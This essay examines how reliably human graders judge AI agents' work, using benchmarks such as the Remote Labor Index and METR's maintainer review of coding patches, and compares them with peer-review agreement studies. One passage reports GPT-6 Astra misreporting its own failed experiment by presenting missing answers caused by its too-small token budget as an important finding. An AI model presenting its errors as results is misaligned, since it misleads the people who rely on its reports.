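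Eleven minutes was often enough to grade the work of 2025's agents, because graders could stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files or similar technical problems, and 36% were incomplete. Graders were instructed through training videos and documents to judge as a client would rather than by their own taste, and to forgive minor flaws in the AI's work if the professional's version had similar ones. The final verdict was the majority of three independent grades, although some projects needed only two.

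Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions until graders agreed on at least 85% of a random subset of projects, and agreement was 94.4% with the final version. The 85% target is easy to meet when most of the work is bad, because two graders who each accepted 8% of deliverables at random would agree 85% of the time.

Even 94.4% agreement is hard to interpret, because the six agents had pass rates between 0.8% and 2.5%. An evaluator who rejected every deliverable without opening it would have matched the final verdict at least 97.5% of the time.

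Mazeika and colleagues don't say exactly what the 94.4% measures. If it is raw agreement between pairs of graders, pairs disagree on 5.6% of the work. In each disagreement one grader accepts and the other rejects, so two equally strict graders must each accept at least 2.8% of the work, even if they never accept the same deliverable. That minimum is higher than the best agent's final pass rate.

The paper does not give pass rates for individual graders, so the table below illustrates what 94.4% agreement would imply at different pass rates. The last column shows agreement on acceptances alone, the measure that Kowalska and colleagues recommend.

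| Share of work each grader accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa | Agreement on acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |

The majority vote narrows the range. A deliverable passes if at least two of the three graders accept it, so the share that any given pair both accept can't be higher than the final pass rate. Each pass also requires at least one of the three possible pairs to accept, so that share, averaged across the pairs, is at least a third of the final pass rate. The six agents' pass rates average about 1.7%. Each grader would then accept between 3.4% and 4.5% of the work, and kappa would be between 0.14 and 0.35.

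If the 94.4% is instead the share of projects on which all three graders agreed, kappa is between 0.21 and 0.46. If it is how often a single grader matched the majority, kappa is between 0.03 and 0.17. These ranges assume that the published pass rates are close to the original majority votes, but they may differ because Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable that graders had marked as a success. If the audit overturned many acceptances, graders originally accepted more work than the published rates suggest, and kappa could be higher.

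The audit was a sensible use of time, because false acceptances matter most when pass rates are this low and there were few acceptances to check. The published pass rates correspond to two to six successful projects out of 240. Manus, the leading agent, would have tied with Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 if the audit had overturned one more acceptance of its work.

Wrong rejections are harder to find. Two of the paper's authors regraded deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case in which graders had wrongly preferred the professional's work. They conclude with 95% confidence that such errors make up at most 5.8% of cases. The false-rejection rate, which is the share of acceptable work that graders reject, could be much higher. If 5.8% of rejections were wrong, an agent with a recorded pass rate of 2.5% would have a true rate of about 8%, and graders would have rejected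 more than two-thirds of its acceptable work. At the published pass rates, 50 random deliverables probably include only one or two acceptable ones, so the check provides little evidence about how graders treat good work.

### Comparisons between two agents

The Remote Labor Index bases its Elo ratings on graders who compare the work of two agents and choose one or call them equal. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average, and graders gave the same answer only 56.9% of the time.

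Agreement of 56.9% looks far worse than 94.4%, but Mazeika and colleagues put the probability that two graders had opposite preferences at only 5.9%. In the remaining 37.2% of cases, one grader preferred an agent and the other saw no difference. GDPval's formula gives half credit for these cases, which raises agreement to 0.569 + 0.372/2, or 75.5%.

Mazeika and colleagues compare the 56.9% agreement with a chance level of 33%, which is correct if graders use the three answers equally often. Under the same assumption, GDPval's formula gives a chance level of 56% and a kappa of about 0.45. If graders instead call half of all pairs equal and split the rest evenly between the other two answers, kappa is about 0.35.

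| Judgement | Agreement (GDPval's formula) | Assumed verdicts | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: model against professional | 70.8% | 40% wins, 10% ties, 50% losses | 51% | 0.40 |
| GDPval: model against professional | 70.8% | 25% wins, 10% ties, 65% losses | 59% | 0.30 |
| Remote Labor Index: accept or reject | 94.4% | 3.4% to 4.5% accepted | 93% to 91% | 0.14 to 0.35 |
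| Remote Labor Index: agent against agent | 75.5% | one third each | 56% | 0.45 |
| Remote Labor Index: agent against agent | 75.5% | 50% equal, 25% for each agent | 63% | 0.35 |

The judgement with the highest published agreement probably has the lowest kappa, so the 94.4% agreement on accept-or-reject verdicts is no reason to think comparisons are less reliable. The table doesn't show that comparisons are more reliable either, because kappa values are only roughly comparable when the mixes of verdicts differ this much.

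### What happens when the work improves

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported much higher pass rates on the Remote Labor Index: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Human graders still judge the work, although the developers of both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval have also built automated graders.

Mazeika and colleagues had predicted that agreement would fall as deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. The July post has no new agreement figure. The leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the new results next to the original agreement figure of 94.4%. It gives no confidence interval for the pass rates. For Fable 5, a standard 95% interval for 240 projects runs from about 11% to 20%, without accounting for differences between graders.

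Raw agreement should fall even if graders are as good as before. Two graders who each accept 15.8% of the work would agree 73% of the time by chance. If kappa stayed between 0.14 and 0.35, they would agree on 77% to 83% of deliverables. If they still agreed on 94.4%, kappa would be 0.79, and the verdicts on Fable 5 would be far more reliable than those on the 2025 agents probably were. A new agreement figure would be much more informative than the old one.

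The work is probably also harder to grade. In the July setup, a second AI agent acts as a critic. It opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, and the first agent revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. This should remove many of the missing files and broken layouts that used to let a grader reject a project within minutes, although it didn't prevent GPT-5.5's fake bathroom render.

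A fixed time limit could also affect results for projects of different lengths. The Center for AI Safety found that pass rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer, and concluded that a time horizon doesn't suit the benchmark. It attributes this pattern to the many things besides length that make a project hard for AI. Transcribing music, for example, can be quick for a professional but too hard for current agents.

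That is plausible, but grading might also contribute. In 20 minutes, a grader can inspect most of a small logo project but only a fraction of a 100-hour project, and so may miss more of its faults. In GDPval, where graders took much longer, win rates fell steadily with task length. This comparison is weak evidence because the two benchmarks contain very different work. Measuring error rates separately for short and long projects would settle the question.

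### Epoch AI's own work and other 2026 evaluations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models can do its employees' jobs. In the October test, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get and one attempt per task, without human help.

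Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored agents' work with a rubric based on what Epoch expects of its employees. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the pass rate on an acceptability judgement would have been zero.

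When the pass rate is zero, two graders who reject everything agree 100% of the time whether or not they can tell good work from bad, and kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on the first attempt, which made its mix of tasks more one-sided. That is reasonable for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it leaves fewer deliverables for testing whether graders recognise good work.

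In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a budget of tokens (the units of text that a model produces), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the conclusions might accept a report that a grader who checked the settings would reject.

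*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the standard for employees. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The index may miss skills that matter in Epoch's work. The graders may also have been unusually strict, which a second grader's verdicts on the same deliverables would help to check.

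The October post, which summarises a longer report, gives no measure of agreement between graders. It also omits who graded the work, how many people graded each item and whether they knew which model had produced it. Hiding the source may be getting easier for images, at least from the general public. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults correctly identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. A designer who knows the house style and has an hour to examine an image might do better.

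*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does report agreement between experts, but it tests how well AI models judge research ideas, not whether agents can complete long tasks. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements, and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals, each with a preferred proposal.

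They estimate that researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.54, higher than the likely values for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. But the estimate covers only the selected pairs, and the selection removed many of the difficult cases. If an evaluator of agents discarded borderline deliverables in the same way, the pass rate would describe only the work that was easy to judge.

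## Asking maintainers to re-review code that was already accepted

Agreement between graders doesn't measure how often they reject good work. An evaluator can measure this by adding work already known to be good to the grading queue, without telling graders which items those are. If graders reject 15 of 50 such items, their false-rejection rate is about 30%.

Such controls would have helped the Remote Labor Index, whose graders saw almost no good work by agents. A second professional would have to produce them, because graders already use the first professional's version as the reference.

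Open-source software suits the method because projects keep a public record of the code they accept. A contributor proposes a change, called a patch or pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code or ask for revisions.

### METR's two studies

The August 2025 study, in which METR's staff judged none of 15 submissions fit to merge, did not have them grade human patches as a control. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of problem they looked for, so the staff probably weren't rejecting good code over minor problems, but they did not maintain these projects. At 95% confidence, zero acceptances out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of mergeable submissions of up to 18% if the staff never rejected good work, and up to 27% if they rejected a third of it.

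In March 2026 METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which real maintainers did the grading. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by agents running five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same benchmark tasks, which the projects had already merged.

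Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, in private copies of each project restored to its state at the time. METR did not tell them who had written each patch. It said that humans had written some of them, but not that the projects had already accepted those. It also asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four submissions that passed the human-written tests in the 2025 study.

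The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches (32 of 47). They also estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. Most of the rejected human patches therefore needed only modest changes.

On average, the agents' patches passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests 34.9 percentage points more often than maintainers accepted them. METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers rejecting good work could therefore explain nearly a third of the original gap.

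Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

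Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates, by 15.5 points a year before the correction and 9.6 after it. Some of the apparent lag therefore came from noisy grading, which usually shrinks gaps. The corrected difference of 9.6 points has a standard error of 5.5, and it falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

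Maintainers saw several patches for the same problem in successive waves, so earlier patches could have influenced how they judged later ones. METR found no sign of this. It compared patches for the same problem, allowing for differences between models, and estimated that acceptance rose by 1.6 points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7. But a fall of 5 points per wave, or 20 points from the first wave to the fifth, would also fit the data, so the estimate can't rule out such an influence.

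### Correcting for false rejections

METR gives the example of a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time. Dividing by 0.68 raises its score to 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept bad patches.

If maintainers instead accept 5% of unacceptable patches, the corrected score is (0.34 − 0.05) / (0.68 − 0.05), or 46%. That is slightly too low for this study because METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected, so maintainers could wrongly accept only patches that passed. If 70% of the model's patches passed, the corrected score is about 48%.

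Some evidence suggests that false acceptances were rare. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the automated tests, and accepted a patch for only one problem. METR used this to check whether the tests reject valid work, but it also suggests that maintainers seldom accept broken code. However, they may be more lenient towards code that works but is badly written, and METR did not choose the 31 patches at random.

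A better measurement would need patches known to be bad as controls, and these are hard to find. *MathlibPR* (2026) examined 30 patches that a library of computer-checked mathematics had never merged. Reviewers had recorded a technical concern about only 20 of them, so an unmerged patch isn't necessarily a bad one.

The small number of human patches matters more than false acceptances do. Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47, so the 95% confidence interval for their acceptance rate runs from 54% to 80%. A raw score of 34% could therefore correspond to an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR says its error bars leave out this uncertainty. Including it raises the standard error of the 24-point gap from 2.7 to about 4.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 16 to 33 points.

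The gap is still well above zero. Maintainers accepted roughly 40% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, so false rejections could explain the whole gap only if maintainers accepted just 40% or so of acceptable patches. That is below the whole interval for the human patches. A gap also remains under a more lenient standard, which counts a patch as a success when maintainers rate it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The raw gap is then 23.8 points, and adjusting for the 85% of human patches that meet this standard reduces it to about 18 points.

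All these figures depend on maintainers rejecting good agent patches as often as good human ones, which is hard to check. Human contributors usually revise a patch in response to reviewers before a project merges it, while the agents had one attempt. Acceptable agent patches are therefore more likely to be borderline, and graders probably reject borderline work more often. If maintainers accept 58% of acceptable agent patches instead of 68%, a raw score of 34% corresponds to a corrected score of 59%. Maintainers may also have accepted some human patches because they recognised them, which would make the 68% too high and the correction too small.

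The automated tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor benchmark, are broken. Some of their tests require details that the task description never mentions, and others let incomplete work pass. OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but it chose tasks on which models got inconsistent results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample can't show how common the faults are in the whole benchmark. In METR's study, a patch that failed the tests also counted as a maintainer rejection, so an unfair test would lower both the agent's test score and its maintainer score. This would affect the level of both scores more than the gap between them.

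### Why maintainers rejected a third of the human patches

Some of the 32% is probably ordinary disagreement between reviewers. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from two large software communities, OpenStack and Qt. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions received both positive and negative scores. When the positive and negative scores were equally strong, the project still merged the patch 71% of the time. Many merged patches therefore had a reviewer who objected at some stage. Objections to the final version are probably less common, because most of these disagreements arose by the third or fourth revision.

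Developers agree fairly well about whether code is correct. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 machine-generated patches, with the correct human fix alongside. Five developers judged each patch, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.69, well above the likely values for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A majority judged 35 of the patches correct, but 12 of those had at least one dissenter. On average, a developer rejected between 7% and 14% of the patches that the majority judged correct. If maintainers are about as reliable on correctness, most of their 32% rejection rate has other causes, such as differing views of what counts as clean code.

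A project's standards can also change. The benchmark's problems are old, so a maintainer might reject a patch for lacking something that the project requires now but did not require when it merged the patch. That rejection is correct by today's standards. If all the rejections were of this kind, the maintainers would have made no mistakes, and a raw score of 34% would need no correction as an estimate of what the project would accept today.

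The study's conditions may have led to some extra rejections. Projects normally run automatic checks on every patch, such as tests and formatting checks, but METR could not keep these running on old versions of the code. It told maintainers that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to do their best without the usual tools. A cautious reviewer might still have asked for changes that the checks would have shown were unnecessary. METR also paid a bonus to maintainers whose peers rated their reviews highly, which might have encouraged them to look for faults.

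Some of the merged patches may have been bad all along. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software documentation, gives four examples of merged documentation whose instructions don't work. In one, a stray slash in a command stops the software from finding what it is supposed to deploy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen did so by the paper's criterion, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Outright failures should be rarer among METR's human patches, all of which pass the benchmark's tests. But if one in ten was unacceptable and maintainers rejected all of those, they would have accepted 76% of the good ones, and a raw score of 34% would correspond to 45%.

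An evaluator who wants known-good controls should also check who accepted the work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The developer who made the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so most of these merges show only that the developer was satisfied.

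METR can't separate these causes because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. Even for scikit-learn, which had two maintainers in the study, METR divided the patches between them at random. A second verdict on each of the 47 human patches would have helped. Two maintainers who each accept 68% of the patches would agree on about 56% of them if the rejections were pure chance, and on all of them if every rejection came from a new standard that both apply.

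Having one reviewer per patch also makes the differences between projects hard to interpret. The corrected gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest may have stricter standards, its maintainer may be personally strict, or the agents may have written worse code for it. Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they asked one maintainer per project to review documentation. The maintainers differed on whether style or organisation mattered most, and on whether pages should be self-contained or reveal detail gradually. Liu and colleagues considered each of these views defensible, but a project's results depended on which maintainer they had recruited.

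### From 50 minutes to 8

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using estimates of how long each problem would take a human.

| Model | 50% horizon, automated tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
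| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The choice of grader changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5 ranks second when graded by automated tests but ties for last when graded by maintainers, which fits its weakness in code quality.

METR says the tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon by a factor of about seven, giving 50 minutes where maintainer review gives 8. But METR describes fitting the curve to the maintainers' merge decisions and mentions no adjustment for the human baseline, so it appears to have used their raw verdicts. If maintainers accept only 68% of good patches, a 50% acceptance rate corresponds to a true success rate of 0.5 / 0.68, or about 74%. The 8-minute horizon would then be the task length at which about three-quarters of the model's patches are acceptable, while the 50-minute horizon is the length at which half of them pass the tests.

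The comparable figure for maintainers is the task length at which they accept 34% of patches. How much longer that is than 8 minutes depends on β, the steepness of the curve. The formula for recorded horizons gives a true horizon of about 22 minutes if β is 1, and 44 minutes if β is 0.6. A horizon of 44 minutes would be almost as long as the one from the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the 24-point gap in pass rates that remains after the same correction, so 22 minutes is probably closer.

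Even that is a rough estimate. A β of 1 would raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon from 2 minutes to about 6, which is longer than its horizon on the tests. That can't be right if every acceptable patch passes the tests, as METR assumes. METR also warns that the horizons are unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the curves have to extend beyond that range. Maintainers' standards seem to shorten Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, but perhaps by a factor of two or three instead of seven.

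### Newer models and longer tasks

The five models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the 24-point gap does not describe current agents. As of mid-November 2026, METR had not posted a repeat of the study in its *Notes*, where it publishes smaller research updates.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor, takes a different approach. In this benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what a patch must do to be mergeable, and tests and machine judges apply those criteria. Each task's writer must also produce a valid solution that differs from the original and check that it passes. This is a kind of known-good control for the criteria, although the same person writes both the criteria and the solution.

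Written criteria can still reflect one person's taste. One FrontierCode task requires a single function to handle all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. Another maintainer might have merged it with a comment. Lu and colleagues do not report how often maintainers would reject code that their projects had already accepted.

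The 68% acceptance rate should stay relevant for longer than the 24-point gap, because it concerns human patches and doesn't depend on which models are current. But those patches changed only about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's 2025 study. False rejections could be more common on long tasks, which give graders more to object to. On the other hand, a maintainer can easily ask for changes, and the contributor usually makes them and tries again. A client who has to accept or refuse a finished project might tolerate faults that a maintainer would ask to have fixed.

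## Repeat-review experiments in scientific peer review

METR assigned only one maintainer to each patch, so it couldn't tell how often a second maintainer would have reached a different verdict. Like a person grading an agent's deliverable, a scientific peer reviewer reads a research paper or grant proposal that may have taken months to produce and gives an overall recommendation. In a few studies, separate groups of reviewers judged the same papers or proposals, so those studies could measure how often verdicts differed.

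### Two committees at NeurIPS

In 2014, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had two independent committees review the same 166 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the results. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, about 10% of its submissions, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reported the results.

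| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected if committees chose by lot | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| The same, if committees chose by lot | 74% | 77% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

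About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The rows for random selection assume that each committee accepts its actual number of papers but picks them at random. Review clearly did better than random selection, but it reduced disagreement by only about a third.

The 2021 figures count 118 withdrawn papers as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes these papers and reports a disagreement rate of 26.6% and a lower kappa of 0.31.

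The NeurIPS committees look less consistent than the maintainers in METR's study, who rejected 32% of the human patches that projects had already merged. Some of this difference may arise because NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of its submissions, whereas the maintainers could accept any number of patches.

A committee's decision also draws on several people's opinions. Most papers in 2021 had four reviews, and the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. Individual reviewers agree less than that. The Spearman-Brown formula connects the two:

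reliability of the average of k reviewers = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Huang calculates that a correlation of 0.586 with four reviewers implies that the reliability of a single reviewer, r, is about 0.26. This lower figure is the right comparison for an evaluation with one grader per deliverable, such as METR's. For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence used a different method and estimated, less pessimistically, that 50% of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

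Cortes and Lawrence also found no correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere got more citations if their scores were higher. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Grant reviewers seem to have a similar problem. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 funded grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all with percentile scores of 20 or better, and found that the scores predicted each grant's productivity poorly.

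Citations measure quality imperfectly, and correlations shrink when the sample includes only successful work. Still, graders who can reliably tell a broken 3D model from a usable one may be much worse at ranking two usable ones.

### Why disagreement concentrates near the threshold

Suppose a committee's average score equals a paper's true quality plus noise, and the committee accepts every paper that scores above a fixed threshold. If c is the chance that a committee accepts a particular paper, two independent committees disagree about it with probability 2c(1 − c).

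Each committee has a 50% chance of accepting a paper exactly at the threshold, so the committees disagree half the time. If a paper's true quality is one standard deviation of the noise above the threshold, each committee accepts it 84% of the time and they disagree 27% of the time. At two standard deviations, they disagree only 4% of the time. The disagreement rates are the same for papers equally far below the threshold.

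This simple model fits the 2021 experiment well. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.586 between the two committees' scores, and an acceptance rate of 22.7% for each committee, the committees should disagree on about 22% of papers. They actually disagreed on 23%. In the model, 41% of papers have a true quality within one standard deviation of the threshold, and those papers account for about three-quarters of the disagreements.

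*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* examined research funding applications that reviewers scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and applied a hypothetical funding line at 2.0. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores were further apart on the poorer applications. This can happen because fundable scores are all within one point of the line, while unfundable scores can be three points away. Two reviewers who score an application 3 and 4 would both reject it, but two who score it 1.5 and 2.2 would disagree about funding it.

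Beygelzimer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. The table below uses the model to show why, keeping the correlation at 0.586 and changing only the share of papers that each committee accepts.

| Share accepted | Committees disagree on | Accepted papers the other committee rejects | The same, if committees chose by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
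| 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 22.7% | 22% | 49% | 77% |
| 10% | 12% | 62% | 90% |
| 5% | 7% | 70% | 95% |

When each committee accepts only 5% of papers, the two agree on 93% of decisions, but each rejects 70% of the papers the other accepts. The 2025 agents on the Remote Labor Index had lower pass rates than that. But the quality of their work probably didn't follow a normal distribution, because many deliverables were far from acceptable. If few deliverables were borderline, graders would have agreed about acceptances more often than the table implies.

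### Grant proposals

Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The foundation had funded half of the proposals. The new reviewers followed the same procedure, and their scores would have reversed 25% of the decisions.

That disagreement rate is almost the same as at NeurIPS, but it represents better agreement relative to chance. Half of the proposals were funded, so random selection would reverse 50% of decisions, which makes kappa 0.5. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on apparently random elements.

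Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) got a much worse result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They replicated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement between reviewers. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

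*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers might find the same three weaknesses in an application, yet one gives it a good score and the other a poor one. If one reviewer is harsher than the other in this way on every application, the difference between them is level noise.

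All 25 applications had won funding, either immediately or after a revision, so they were unusually strong. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that such a sample can't show that peer review is arbitrary, because strong applications differ less from each other, which lowers the ICC. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications of all levels of quality, they found an ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, the estimate fell to exactly zero once less than 69% of the total remained.

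Erosheva and colleagues also point out that when each proposal has only two or three reviews, standard methods can estimate reliability as exactly zero even if the proposals really differ.

Erosheva and colleagues' demonstration probably exaggerates how much the choice of applications affected Pier and colleagues' result. They picked the strong applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes more of the variation than picking them by separate reviews would. Pier and colleagues' applications had won funding through earlier reviews. If those reviews were as reliable as an average of three NIH reviewers and selected the top 18% of applications, the share Erosheva and colleagues give, the ICC among the selected applications should be about 0.21, assuming quality and scores are normally distributed. If the earlier reviews had identified the best 18% perfectly,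 it should be about 0.10. The first value is above Pier and colleagues' confidence interval and the second is inside it, so selection explains much of the result but perhaps not all of it.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, avoided the problem of too few reviews by using an experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with an average of about 26 reviewers per proposal. The NIH had funded half of the proposals on first submission. It had rejected the other half but later funded revised versions of them. Forscher and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average of three reviewers, and found that reaching 0.5 would take 12. By the Spearman-Brown formula, both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer. This sample also lacked the weakest proposals, since all 48 eventually won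 funding in some form. The low estimate is still hard to dismiss, because the sample covered a wider range than Pier and colleagues' and had many more reviews per proposal.

The difference between 0.34 and 0.08 for a single reviewer matters for agent evaluations because graders could easily reach a high ICC on a set with both very weak and very strong agents, but a low ICC on the three best agents. An evaluator who wants to compare those three should measure agreement on their work alone, with enough graders per deliverable to get a usable estimate.

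Some funders report good agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement between the experts, almost always three per proposal, who assessed applications for European Union research grants. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. Reviewers can agree closely by giving every proposal a similar high score without telling the proposals apart, so this result need not contradict Erosheva and colleagues, who expect strong proposals to lower the ICC. The 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index likewise doesn't show that graders can tell better work from worse.

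### Journal manuscripts

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21). That kappa is near the bottom of the 0.14 to 0.35 range estimated earlier for accept-or-reject verdicts on the Remote Labor Index.

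The true average may be lower still, because studies of more manuscripts found less agreement. According to Bornmann and colleagues, the expected ICC falls from 0.40 to 0.34 as the number of manuscripts rises from 100 to 500. They attribute this to publication bias, with small studies published only if they find high agreement and large ones published regardless. Giving large studies more weight in the average gives an ICC of 0.23. Publication bias could also affect evaluations of agents, since developers decide whether to publish their agreement figures.

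Bornmann and colleagues found no clear difference in reviewer agreement between scientific disciplines, or between journals that hide authors' names from reviewers and those that don't. Studies that did not describe the rating scale reported higher agreement, which Bornmann's team takes as a sign that those studies were of poor quality.

Not everyone accepts that journal reviewers are unreliable. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* examined a German journal, *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*. It again raises the dispute over the kappa paradox, and argues for replacing Cohen's kappa with other versions of the statistic. By those measures, reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance but not about rejection.

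Decades ago, psychologists ran an experiment similar to METR's known-good controls. Peters and Ceci took twelve published articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones, and sent the articles back to the journals that had printed them. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts that only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine of the articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly citing serious methodological flaws.

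The invented affiliations may have caused some of those rejections. A journal that rejects 80% of its submissions would also reject about seven out of nine articles if it chose at random. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often reviewers miss good work, although it is striking that they found serious flaws in articles their own journals had published. METR's control was better because it hid human patches among agents' patches without giving them a false and unflattering origin.

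### Estimates for ICLR, 2017 to 2027

According to Huang, only the two NeurIPS experiments directly measure how often a conference's decisions would change with new reviewers. More recent estimates come from statistical models of public review scores at ICLR, another large machine learning conference.

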